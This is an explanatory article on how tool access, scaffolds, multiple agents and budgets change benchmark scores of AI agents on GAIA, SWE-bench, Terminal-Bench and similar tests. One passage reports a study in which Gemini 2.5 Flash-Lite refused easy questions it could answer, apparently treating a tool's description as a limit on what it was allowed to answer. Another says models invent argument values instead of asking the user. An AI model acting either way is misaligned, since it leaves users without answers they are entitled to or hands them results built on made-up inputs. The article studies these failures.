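# How access to tools, other agents and larger models changes the measured capability of AI systems over time

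## What a score measures when a model can use tools and other models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems and track progress from year to year, usually reporting a single score, the percentage of tasks a system got right. When language models could answer only from what they had learned in training, that score mostly measured the model itself. Current systems search the web during a test, write and run programs, and pass parts of the work to copies of themselves, so their scores also depend on how much of this the tester allows.

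In *GAIA*, Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, to name the city where some moth specimens from Vietnam ended up. An entomologist named Kuznetzov had described the specimens, and a 2010 paper by Nedoshivina dealt with them. Without tools, GPT-4 replied that it could not browse the internet, and gave no city. This tested the *model* alone, meaning a trained network with fixed weights and no way to find out anything it had not learned in training.

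GPT-4 got the answer when it had a web browser. It sent the Bing search engine a query built from the names in the question, and the results included a catalogue whose title gave the specimens' location as the Zoological Institute in St Petersburg. The query was a *tool call*, a request for an outside program to run and return its output. The model itself only produces text, so other software has to detect the request, run the search, add the result to the text the model reads and let the model continue. That software is the *scaffold* (many sources call it a harness). An *agent* is a model running in a scaffold that can take actions and read their results.

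A bigger system might put several agents on the same question. One of them, the *orchestrator*, would split the task into finding the 2010 paper, looking for Kuznetzov's name in museum catalogues, and checking whether the collection has moved since. It would give each part to a *subagent*, perhaps another copy of GPT-4 or a different model, and assemble an answer from their results. For a lookup this short, the extra agents would mostly use up tokens, the word pieces in which models read and write. The *token budget* is the maximum number of tokens a system may process or produce on a task.

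GPT-4 searched the live web, but many evaluators prefer a *closed test environment*, or sandbox, an isolated computer system in which they decide what an agent can reach. A closed version of the moth question would need a stored copy of the catalogue; without one, even a sensible search would find nothing. Mialon and colleagues worried that closed environments may measure how well an assistant has learned one particular set of programming interfaces. They concede that pages on the open web change and disappear, so a benchmark that relies on them decays.

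Researchers developed the basic methods for giving language models tools between 2021 and 2023. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 on about 6,000 human demonstrations of answering questions through a text-based browser, so that the model could issue commands to search, click, scroll and quote. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) used only a few worked examples in the prompt, with no training, to make Google's PaLM model alternate between a written thought, an action such as a Wikipedia lookup, and the result of that action, a loop that many scaffolds still run. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) trained tool use into the model's weights. The researchers had a model insert candidate tool calls into ordinary text, ran the calls, kept those whose results made the next words easier to predict, and trained the model on the resulting text. They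 could also disable the calls, which gave an unusually clean measurement of how much tool access improves performance. On ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, the same weights scored 14.8% with calls disabled and 40.4% with them enabled, when the model nearly always used a calculator. Since 2024, researchers have increasingly used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises with tools over many steps and the training rewards successful attempts (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*).

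### The benchmarks that recur

Three of the benchmarks that matter most for this subject consist of questions with short answers. GAIA has 466 questions, sorted into three levels by roughly how many steps and tools a person needed. People find them tedious but easy, and get 92% right. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected the 2,500 questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* from experts in dozens of subjects, and tried to pick ones that a quick internet search would not answer. These questions are hard for people too. BrowseComp tests search almost exclusively. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), human writers composed its 1,266 questions, whose answers are hard to find and easy to check, and confirmed that ChatGPT failed on them even with browsing.

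The other two benchmarks, SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, test work done on a computer. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. For each issue, the system has to edit a codebase that averages 438,000 lines, and it succeeds if the tests for that issue then pass. Recent results mostly come from later variants such as SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks such as compiling a program, training a model or repairing a configuration. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each with a written instruction, a container (a walled-off software environment) for the agent to work in, a set of tests and a reference solution. A score on one version does not carry over to another,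 and new versions come out quickly. By September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had a section on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

### Four things behind one number

An agent's expected score depends on four things:

$$S = f(M, A, B, T)$$

*M* is the model and *T* is the task set. *A* stands for the *access conditions*, everything the system may use during the test: tools, network, other agents, other models and the scaffold that connects them. *B* is the budget. The budget is also an access condition, but it has its own letter because a tester can raise it gradually, while web search is either available or not. The score is an *expected* one because a model's output is partly random, and two runs rarely give the same result on every task.

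"The model scored 60%" therefore gives *S* and *M* but leaves out the other three. The launch of xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025 shows how this can mislead. According to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, the company reported 25.4% on that exam for the model alone, 38.6% with tools such as web search and code execution, and 44.4% for Grok 4 Heavy, a version that uses several agents. SiliconANGLE (2025) credited Grok 4 with more than 44% *without* any external applications, and compared this with 26.6% for OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web. The nearest comparison when both systems can use tools is 38.6% to 26.6%, while Grok 4 without tools is slightly behind Deep Research, at 25.4%. Neither comparison gives the lead of nearly 18 points that SiliconANGLE's figures imply. xAI also reports 50% on the exam for Grok 4 Heavy. A bigger budget, other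 tools or a subset of the questions (such as only those without images) could each explain the gap between 44.4% and 50%, but readers can't tell which from the percentage alone.

A model's access to information affects its score even when it makes no tool calls. In the original SWE-bench tests, the models could not open files, so Jimenez and colleagues pasted a selection of code into the prompt. Anthropic's Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the issues when a standard text-search method picked the files, and 4.8% when it was given exactly the files that the human programmers had edited.

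The budget and the task set can change a score just as much. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which lists each GAIA result with its scaffold, model and cost, has two entries for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same scaffold. The model got 64.2% of 165 questions right at its high reasoning setting, which lets it write more before answering, and 56.4% without it, a difference of 13 questions. The better run cost $122 and the other $131, so a larger reasoning budget does not always cost more. The score of GPT-4 with plugins fell from 30.3% on GAIA's Level 1 tasks to 9.7% on Level 2 and zero on Level 3.

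Even *M* needs careful definition. Anthropic releases its top model under two names, Fable and Mythos. Both have the same weights, but Fable has safeguards that block certain requests in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser ones. In a table that R&D World (2026) compiled in June from developers' documents, Mythos 5 scores 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Fable 5 scores 84.3%. The safeguards probably explain the gap, since Terminal-Bench includes security tasks.

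In the same table, the ranking of two models depends on whether they have tools. Without tools, Mythos 5 leads its predecessor, Mythos Preview, on Humanity's Last Exam by 59.0% to 56.8%. With tools, Mythos Preview leads by 64.7% to 64.5%, which is effectively a tie on 2,500 questions.

*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) gives a more complete report. GPT-5.5, running in the unmodified terminus-2 scaffold in isolated containers, solved 21 of 36 tasks drawn from Terminal-Bench 2.0, or 58.33%. Another team would need those details, along with a token limit, to repeat the test. With 36 tasks, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, so the two decimal places are not meaningful.

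Knowing the test conditions is still not enough to explain a change between two scores. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, a Princeton-led group, point out that it has become harder to trace a change in an agent's performance to one of its components. The cleanest remedy is to change one thing and hold the rest constant, as *Toolformer* does. The *tool gain* is measured this way, by subtracting a model's score without tools from the same model's score with tools on the same tasks.

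### Percentage points and log-odds

The tool gain is measured in percentage points, so a rise from 59.0% to 64.5% is a gain of 5.5 points. Points are the right unit for measuring how many more tasks a system completes. They are less useful for comparing gains from different starting scores, because a system that starts at 95% can gain at most 5 points.

Log-odds get round this. The odds are successes divided by failures, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

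$$\text{log-odds}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The log-odds of a score are 0 at 50%, ln(88/12) = 1.99 at 88%, and ln(93.3/6.7) = 2.63 at 93.3%. In the table below, the Mythos 5 scores come from R&D World and the Claude 2 scores from Jimenez and colleagues.

| Change in access | Score | Gain in points | Odds | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 on SWE-bench: files from text search, then the right files | 1.96% → 4.8% | 2.8 | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.93 |
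| Mythos 5 on Humanity's Last Exam: no tools, then tools | 59.0% → 64.5% | 5.5 | 1.44 → 1.82 | 0.23 |
| Mythos 5 on BrowseComp: one agent, then several | 88.0% → 93.3% | 5.3 | 7.33 → 13.93 | 0.64 |

The two Mythos 5 gains look the same in points, but the BrowseComp gain is larger in log-odds. Using several agents removed 44% of the failures on BrowseComp, while tools removed 13% of the failures on Humanity's Last Exam. Claude 2's gain is the largest of the three in log-odds, though it is the smallest in points.

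The case for log-odds comes from the simplest statistical model of an exam, in which the log-odds of success equal the system's ability minus the task's difficulty. If this model held and all the tasks were equally hard, a given improvement in ability would always add the same amount in log-odds, but it would add fewer percentage points as the score got closer to 0% or 100%. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, so this is an approximation.

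Log-odds are also unreliable near 0% and 100%. At either limit they are infinite, so GPT-4's zero on GAIA Level 3 has no usable value. Near 100%, errors in the benchmark can distort them. Suppose that 40 of BrowseComp's 1,266 reference answers were wrong, so that every system failed those questions. Leaving them out would barely change Mythos 5's gain from several agents in percentage points, to 5.5, but would raise it from 0.64 to 0.97 in log-odds. When the two scales rank two gains differently, it is worth checking the raw counts before relying on either.

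### Three spans of time

Access to tools and other models changes scores over three time spans. The shortest is a single run, which may last minutes or days, as the system spends its budget on more searches, attempts or subagents. A *capability curve* plots the score against the budget allowed, and a published score is one point on it. The curve can flatten early. For example, Yao and colleagues stopped their agents after seven steps on one set of questions because further steps did not improve the results.

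*M* changes from one model generation to the next, and the other three usually change with it. Claude 2 scored 1.96% on SWE-bench in 2023, and Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified in 2026. Most of that difference is surely real progress, but Claude 2 worked from pasted files on the full set of issues, while the later score is for a different selection. The value of tools also changes with the model. In the *Toolformer* experiments, tools did little for the smallest networks and began to help at around 775 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). On Humanity's Last Exam, however, the gain from tools fell from 7.9 points for Mythos Preview to 5.5 for Mythos 5.

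The third span begins when testing ends. The model's weights stay the same, but someone may write a better scaffold or release a new tool, tokens may get cheaper, or a stronger model may become available for the old one to call. A model can also lose access to tools. While Mialon and colleagues were testing GPT-4, plugins in OpenAI's store kept changing or disappearing, and the company removed its official search tool and later restored it. They chose the plugins by hand for each question, and they describe the resulting score of 30.3% as a hard-to-reproduce estimate of what GPT-4 could do with stable, automatically chosen tools. Judging before release what a model will be able to do a year later is harder still, because the tools that will matter by then may not exist yet.

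## How tools raise a score, and how they lower it

The tool gain is a net figure. A model with tools usually gets some questions right that it would otherwise have missed, and misses some that it would otherwise have gotten right. A gain of 2 points could mean that 2% of the answers changed from wrong to right and none from right to wrong, or that the figures were 12% and 10%.

### The steps of a tool call

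The model first has to decide whether to call a tool. Many current models signal this choice in the first token they write, according to *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026), and they can err by calling a tool unnecessarily or by failing to call one the task requires. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) proposes that a call makes sense only if the model can't do the task well enough alone and the expected benefit of the call is positive. GPT-4 needed help with the moth specimens, but a calculator would not have helped. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that agents tend to call tools indiscriminately, even for problems they could solve directly.

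A model with access to a tool sometimes neither calls it nor answers the question. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, asked six models 500 easy questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. The models first had no tools, and then had a related tool that could not supply the answer, such as a lookup service for astronomical data. The share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell furthest, from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. Without tools it correctly identified an anemometer, but with a weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. It apparently took the tool's description as a limit on what it was allowed to answer. Adding one sentence about the tool's scope to the instructions raised Flash-Lite's score to 64.4%. Two of the six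 models, GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast, were almost unaffected by having the tool.

To call a tool, a model has to choose one and fill in its arguments, the values the tool works on. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) sorts the failures described in 27 papers. Models pick the wrong tool, invent functions that don't exist, and supply arguments with the wrong name, type or value. When a request leaves out something the tool requires, they tend to make up a plausible value instead of asking the user. That mistake is hard to catch because the tool runs normally and returns a correct result for the made-up value.

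The model then has to read the result, and it can fail at this even if the tool is perfect. In one condition of an experiment on grade-school word problems, *Are Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) used a calculator that always returned the correct final answer to the problem, whatever the model typed in. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini got 82.2% of the problems right with this calculator, compared with 90.7% without one.

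The last step is to revise, for instance by trying another query when the first finds nothing. Agents often do this badly. Albayaydh and colleagues describe them repeating failed calls, rereading files and building on an early mistake that they never undo. Suppose each of the four steps before revision works 98% of the time. A single call then works 92% of the time (0.98⁴), and a chain of ten calls that must all succeed works only 45% of the time. A model that detects a failed call and tries again can succeed much more often.

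### Facts, exact computation and feedback

Search can supply facts that the model lacked, as it did for GPT-4 and the moths. How much it helps depends on whether a query can find the missing fact. In *ReVision*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-397B, a large Alibaba model, on six sets of questions about images, with and without web search and Python. With the tools, its score on VisualSimpleQA, a set of factual questions, rose from 55.2% to 65.6%, but its score on WorldVQA, which also tests factual knowledge, stayed at 36.3%. Perhaps the model could not recognise many of the objects in WorldVQA's images, and so had nothing to search for.

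Code execution lets a language model compute answers exactly, such as the digits of a product, instead of predicting them one token at a time. The calculator in the *Toolformer* experiments helped so much because the model was bad at arithmetic. A model that already does arithmetic reliably would gain much less from it.

Tests and compilers don't supply any part of the answer, but they can show a model that its answer is wrong while it can still fix it. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, repair C++ programs. The model could build and test its code from the start, but often submitted without doing so. After the scaffold began to remind it when it tried to submit without these checks, its score on the 20 development tasks rose from 62.5% to 72.5%. Checks can also miss errors. Test runners for TypeScript often skip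 type-checking, so the compiler may still reject a program that passes its tests.

### Rescued and spoiled answers

Suppose that a model attempts the same questions with and without tools. Let *S*₀ be its score without them. Tools spoil a share *h* of its successes, which leaves *S*₀(1 − *h*). They also rescue a share *r* of its failures, which adds (1 − *S*₀)*r*. The score with tools, *S*₁, is the sum:

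$$S_1 = S_0(1-h) + (1-S_0)\,r$$

Suppose a tool rescues 25% of the tasks a model would fail without it (*r* = 25%) and spoils 5% of those it would pass (*h* = 5%). A model that scores 40% without the tool keeps 38 points and adds 15 from the tasks it would have failed, so it reaches 53%. A model that scores 80% without the tool keeps 76 points and adds 5, so it reaches 81%. The tool therefore raises the weaker model's score by 13 points and the stronger model's by only 1.

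Subtracting *S*₀ from both sides gives the tool gain:

$$S_1 - S_0 = (1-S_0)\,r - S_0\,h$$

The gain is zero when *S*₀ = *r*/(*r* + *h*), which is about 83% in this example. Above that, tools lower the score. A model that starts at 95% drops to 91.5%, because it fails so rarely that tools spoil more tasks than they rescue.

The identity is exact for any two completed runs on the same questions, since it only counts answers. Using it to predict a different model's score requires assuming that *r* and *h* stay constant, which is often wrong. Several published results include enough data to calculate both rates. Pan and colleagues report that 9.70% of their 11,572 questions went from right to wrong when tools became available. The model had answered 57.81% correctly without tools, so *h* was 9.70/57.81, or 17%. Its final score was 60.13%, so 12.02% of all questions must have gone from wrong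 to right, which is 28% of its original failures (*r*). The other rows of the table come from similar arithmetic, and the last column gives the starting score at which the gain would be zero.

| Source | Test | Score without tools → with tools | *r* | *h* | Zero gain at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | All six image sets, Qwen3.5 | 57.8% → 60.1% | 28% | 17% | 63% |
| Pan and colleagues | VisualSimpleQA only | 55.2% → 65.6% | 43% | 16% | 73% |
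| Pan and colleagues | WorldVQA only | 36.3% → 36.3% | 11% | 20% | 36% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Word problems, Qwen3-4B | 85.4% → 52.1% | 32% | 45% | 42% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Word problems, GPT-4.1-mini | 90.7% → 76.6% | 24% | 18% | 57% |
| Zhang and colleagues | HotpotQA questions, GPT-4.1-mini | 87.1% → 86.4% | 34% | 6% | 86% |
| Paturi and colleagues | Questions outside the tool's scope, six models | 98.2% → 63.5% | 29% | 36% | 45% |

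The rates vary a great deal, even for one model with one set of tools. Applying Qwen3.5's overall rates to WorldVQA would predict a score of 48% with tools, which is 12 points too high. The rates also vary between models on the same task. *VisualNeedle* (2026), a test of finding small details in crowded images, counts the questions that tools fixed and broke for each model. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the best results, such as 129 questions fixed and 11 broken. Of two other models, one fixed 75 questions and broke 20, and the other fixed 63 and broke 16.

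Part of both rates is luck. If a model has a 60% chance of getting each question right and is run twice without tools, the second run will on average "spoil" 40% of the first run's successes and "rescue" 60% of its failures, while the score stays the same. The models tested by Paturi and colleagues missed 55 questions without tools and got 16 of those right with a tool that, by design, could not answer them. That is a rescue rate of 29%, higher than the 25% in the worked example, and chance probably explains most of it. Running the tool-free condition twice would show how many answers change without a tool. Chance affects the net gain less, because random changes in the two directions tend to cancel out.

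### The tool-use tax

Zhang and colleagues tested which part of using a tool makes answers worse. They took 500 grade-school math word problems from GSM8K and made four more versions of each by adding related but unhelpful sentences. They did the same with questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several passages. Three models first reasoned in writing without tools, then answered a prompt in the style used for tool calls, then called a dummy tool that returned nothing useful, and finally used a working tool. The table gives their accuracy on the word problems, including when the calculator returned the answer itself.

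| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, no tools | 85.4% | 91.4% | 90.7% |
| Tool-style prompt, no tools | 84.8% | 78.6% | 86.8% |
| Dummy calculator | 30.6% | 50.9% | 48.8% |
| Working calculator | 52.1% | 75.8% | 76.6% |
| Calculator that returns the answer | 89.2% | 93.4% | 82.2% |

The change of prompt lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score by 4.0 points, and calling the dummy calculator lowered it by another 37.9. A working calculator raised it by 27.8, leaving a net loss of 14.1 points. The researchers call the loss from the calling procedure the *tool-use tax*. The gain from the working calculator mostly offset this loss. Of the problems that GPT-4.1-mini solved with the working calculator but not with the dummy, it could solve 95.4% by written reasoning alone. On HotpotQA, the equivalent figure was only 56.1%, and the net loss was 0.6 points.

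The setup probably explains much of this loss. The tool prompt told the models to use the calculator for all arithmetic and not to work out answers themselves. A model that followed this instruction had no good way to answer when the calculator was a dummy, so the 37.9-point drop reflects more than the effect of making a call. The study presents the problem as one of noisy text, but the added sentences aren't the main cause, because the gap between scores with and without tools was even wider on the original word problems. There, GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.2% without tools and 75.4% with them. The experiment shows most clearly what happens when a system pushes small models to use a calculator for sums they can already do. An agent that is free to skip the call may lose much less accuracy.

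To recover some of the loss, Zhang and colleagues trained a gate called G-STEP, a small classifier that runs when the model is about to submit its answer. If the gate estimates at least a 5% chance that the model should continue, it sends the model back for another tool call. On word problems excluded from the gate's training, it raised Qwen3-4B's score from 50.6% to 69.1%. A version that also asked the model to reason in words before calling again reached 74.9%, recovering about three-quarters of the gap to the score without tools. That version recovered only 23% of the gap for Qwen3-32B and 5% for GPT-4.1-mini, and no model matched its tool-free score on either task. With such a low threshold, the gate probably sends the model back often, so telling the model to check every answer might work nearly as well.

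Tools can also make answers worse by cutting reasoning short. In the image tests, Qwen3.5 wrote an average of 4,915 tokens of reasoning per question without tools and 3,023 with them. Pan and colleagues therefore added an optional tool that calls the same model again, without search or code, to re-examine the image and the evidence so far. This raised the overall score from 60.1% to 64.7%. More reasoning was not enough by itself, since a prompt to think more before acting lowered the WorldVQA score from 36.3% to 30.7%.

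A dummy version of the new tool, which returned only a placeholder, still raised the VisualSimpleQA score from 65.6% to 71.0%, most of the way to the working version's 73.1%. The tool's description encourages the model to plan and weigh its evidence, and that seems to have helped even when the tool did nothing. The dummy made little difference on the two other sets tested. Still, a tool's description can evidently change a score in either direction, whether or not the tool contributes anything.

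### Which models benefit

If *r* and *h* were the same for every model, weak models would gain the most from tools, because they have the most failures to rescue. Mo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *AGENTIDEABENCH*, which asked models to propose research hypotheses in 40 scientific subfields. In one condition, each model received a curated list of paper titles and abstracts. In the other, it received only the name of the subfield and up to ten calls to a literature search tool. Models therefore had access to literature in both conditions. Three models scored each hypothesis from 1 to 10 on five qualities, with originality counting most. Two of the judges, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1, were also among the models tested.

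The researchers ranked 28 models by their scores with the reading list and divided them into quarters. When the models had to search for themselves, the weakest quarter lost 0.18 points on average, while the strongest gained 0.76. The quarters in between gained 0.29 and 0.49. GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model, improved from 5.13 to 6.33, and Google's older Gemma-2 27B fell from 4.02 to 3.20. Random error is unlikely to have produced this pattern, because a model that got lucky with the reading list would look stronger than it is but seem to gain less from searching, which is the opposite of the trend. The trend also held when the researchers excluded judges' scores for their own hypotheses.

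Searching raised the feasibility of the hypotheses by 1.21 points but left their originality about the same. Mo and colleagues suggest that strong models use the papers they find to make an original idea more practical, while weak models tend to restate what they have read. Access to better papers explains little of the gain. When the researchers gave each model the papers from its own searches as a fixed list, its score was only 0.08 points higher than with the curated list, a difference that could be chance. Searching interactively added another 0.26 points, but the experiment doesn't show whether this came from choosing what to read next or from working over more turns. Language models gave the scores, and the researchers consider their judgement least reliable for originality.

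A stronger model is likely to do better at every step of a tool call, from choosing a query to revising after a bad result, so its *r* can be higher and its *h* lower. But it also has fewer failures for tools to rescue, and those that remain may be harder. The gain from tools can therefore grow or shrink as models get stronger. This is why it could shrink on Humanity's Last Exam between two generations of Mythos, while stronger models gained more on a test of research ideas.

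### When a new tool displaces other improvements

The C++ reminder that helped Claude Haiku 4.5 came from an automatic process for improving scaffolds. In each round, the model reviews its failed attempts and edits its own prompt, reminders, notes and tools. The model almost never wrote new tools, so Yang and colleagues tested whether a new tool would improve its results. They chose C++ repair tasks where finding duplicated code seemed useful, and ran the process with and without a preinstalled tool for finding duplicates.

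Without the tool, the process raised the model's score on separate test tasks from 11.1% to 22.2%, but with it the score fell slightly, to 9.3%. According to the researchers, the run records show that the process used its rounds to integrate the tool instead of adding useful habits such as testing before submission. The tool also used up steps during the repairs. The result is suggestive, but it comes from one model and one programming language. The percentages match 6 successes in 54 attempts at the start, 12 after improvement without the tool and 5 with it, so the two versions may differ by only seven successes.

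## How the software around a model changes its score

Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose by 10 points when its scaffold included a reminder to test its C++ code before submitting it, with no new tools or changes to the model's weights. Replacing the whole scaffold can have about as large an effect. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder test similar to SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding software, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026).

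### What a scaffold controls

*MedicalHarness* (2026) defines a scaffold by its control over what the model sees, what happens to its actions, and when the attempt ends. These three functions cover a longer list of design choices.

The loop sets the order of work. In ReAct, the model alternates between thought and action, while other scaffolds make it write a plan first or have a second copy of it check the answer. Prompts describe the job, and they can conflict with the benchmark's instructions. In AssistantBench, a test of web research, agents are supposed to leave the answer blank when they can't find the information. Under one scaffold's prompt, they had to return an answer anyway and set a separate marker to "false". *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found that models sometimes submitted their explanation for not answering as the answer, which lowered their accuracy.

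A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and long tasks can overflow it. A scaffold may keep notes outside the window, summarise old steps or delete them. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared three coding scaffolds that handle this limit differently. mini-SWE-agent gives the model a command line but does not manage its history, so an attempt ends when the history no longer fits. Claude Code and OpenCode add tools for searching and editing files, and compress the history automatically.

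Scaffolds also differ in what they retry and when they stop. OpenCode doesn't let the model continue a reply that reaches the limit on output length. With Qwen3.8-27B, it scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds, and Liu and Han link the deficit to these truncated replies. An attempt may stop when the model submits an answer, when a checker approves it, or when the agent runs out of steps, time or money.

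### Three scaffolds on GAIA

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) measured how much the scaffold affects the score when the model and questions stay the same, after publishing the predictions and methods in advance. The baseline was the ReAct scaffold included in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. In the second scaffold, a planner writes a short list of steps, an actor carries them out with tools, and a rater accepts the answer or sends it back. In the third, the model writes a full plan without tools, and an executor then follows it from a fresh prompt. The same model is used for every role.

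Starace tested five models on 139 GAIA questions, 53 from Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2. Each model had three attempts at each question in each scaffold. Of the 6,255 planned attempts, 5,907 finished. The table gives accuracy on Level 2, leaving out attempts that a software defect cut short.

| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Planner, then executor | Largest gap (points) | Gap between the two planning scaffolds (points) |
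|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22.1 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 27.9 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 16.7 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 5.8 | 4.3 |

Opus 4.7 had the largest gap, at 28 points (95% confidence interval 21 to 36). That is more than the 24 points separating Opus from Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model in the test, when both used ReAct. Changing the scaffold also moved Opus from third place with ReAct, 21 points behind GPT-5.5, to first with the planner, actor and rater.

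On Level 2, the ReAct scaffold made an average of 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 9 for the planner, actor and rater scaffold and 6 for the planner and executor scaffold. When a tool call failed partway through, ReAct still reached the right answer in 38% of attempts, compared with 57% and 51% for the other two, respectively. Starace suggests that a rater can catch an error and redirect the work, and that a written plan may remain usable after a failed step, but did not test either explanation.

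The study's main fault is that the scaffolds had different tools. The two planning scaffolds had web search and a text editor, while ReAct had no text editor and used a browser that it operated page by page. The 28-point gap therefore combines the effects of the loop and the tools. The only clean comparison is between the two planning scaffolds. Their scores differ by 1.3 points for Opus, which could easily be chance, and by 26 points for Haiku, which is good evidence that the loop alone can make a large difference to some models.

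Starace also turned off the models' reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before it replies. He had intended to leave it on, but the costs of pilot runs were unpredictable. Reasoning was off for every scaffold, so the comparison is still fair, but it may not apply to models as people now use them. A written plan serves some of the same purposes as reasoning, so a model that already reasons might gain less from a planner.

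### How a defect hid half of a gap

Starace removed the attempts affected by a software error, which widened the gap for Opus on Level 2 from 14 points to 28. Inspect deleted old tool calls to save space. If the model then tried to open a web page whose address had been in the deleted text, Anthropic's service returned an error code that Anthropic's software library did not recognise, so the library could not read the reply. The scaffold sent the malformed reply back with the next request, and the service rejected that request and ended the attempt. Starace patched the library partway through, but some attempts still ended when the model received the error.

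The defect ended 314 attempts, all by Claude models in the two planning scaffolds. ReAct probably escaped because it used its own browser. With the planner, actor and rater, Opus got 180 of its 258 Level 2 attempts right and lost 43 to the defect:

$$\frac{180}{258} = 69.8\% \qquad\qquad \frac{180}{258-43} = 83.7\%$$

ReAct scored 55.8% either way, so removing the lost attempts doubled the gap.

Neither figure is exactly right. Counting the lost attempts as failures treats a crash as a wrong answer, while removing them assumes they would have succeeded as often as the rest. The gap would be 14 points if all 43 had failed and 31 if all had succeeded. The lost attempts were probably harder than average, since the scaffold deletes old text only when an attempt runs long, so the true effect of the design is probably somewhat below 28 points. For someone who used that scaffold while the defect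 was present, though, the real advantage was 14 points.

On Level 1, the same defect created a gap between the scaffolds. With Opus, ReAct appeared to score 7 points higher than the planner-actor-rater scaffold and 13 points higher than the planner-executor scaffold. After Starace removed the affected attempts, all three scored within 3 points of each other.

### Are stronger models less sensitive?

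Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. On Level 1, the gap shrank as predicted, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On Level 2, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, respectively. A statistical test confirmed that scaffold effects differ between models, but most of the other models gained less than Opus from the planning scaffolds. Starace therefore rejected the prediction.

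That conclusion depends heavily on ReAct, which had different tools from the other scaffolds. Between the two planning scaffolds, the Level 2 gaps were 26, 3 and 1 points, the pattern Starace predicted. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest models tested, doesn't fit that pattern because its gap was 11 points. The results show that a strong model can still gain a great deal from a change of scaffold and tools, but not that stronger models are generally more sensitive to the loop itself.

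*Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks. Whether stronger models varied less between scaffolds depended on how success was defined. When only full marks counted, a model's average score had almost no relation to how much its results varied (a correlation of +0.16). With a lower bar for success, stronger models tended to vary less (−0.73).

Starace's other predictions had mixed results. As predicted, at least one model had a gap of 10 points or more on Level 1. The planner, actor and rater beat ReAct on Level 2 for all three Claude models, but the differences for Gemini and GPT-5.5 could be due to chance. A written plan did not give the expected advantage on questions with attached documents, though there were only 16 such questions.

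The "largest gap" is the best score minus the worst, so it can't be negative, and even three identical scaffolds would show a gap through luck. A confidence interval for this measure will therefore nearly always exclude zero, yet Starace treats GPT-5.5's 5.8-point gap as borderline evidence of an effect because its interval does. No direct comparison between two scaffolds shows a reliable difference for GPT-5.5.

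### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard covers more tasks than Starace's experiment, but with less control. Its Princeton-led team completed 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks in programming, web navigation, science and customer service, for about $40,000. Shared software ran the agents on hundreds of virtual machines and recorded their costs and full logs. Most benchmarks had a scaffold designed for them, and three also had a general-purpose one.

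The specialised scaffolds usually scored higher than the general-purpose one. They did so in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published research, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of those 24 comparisons. On Online Mind2Web, which tests how well agents use websites, Claude models scored higher with the Browser-Use scaffold and OpenAI models scored higher with SeeAct.

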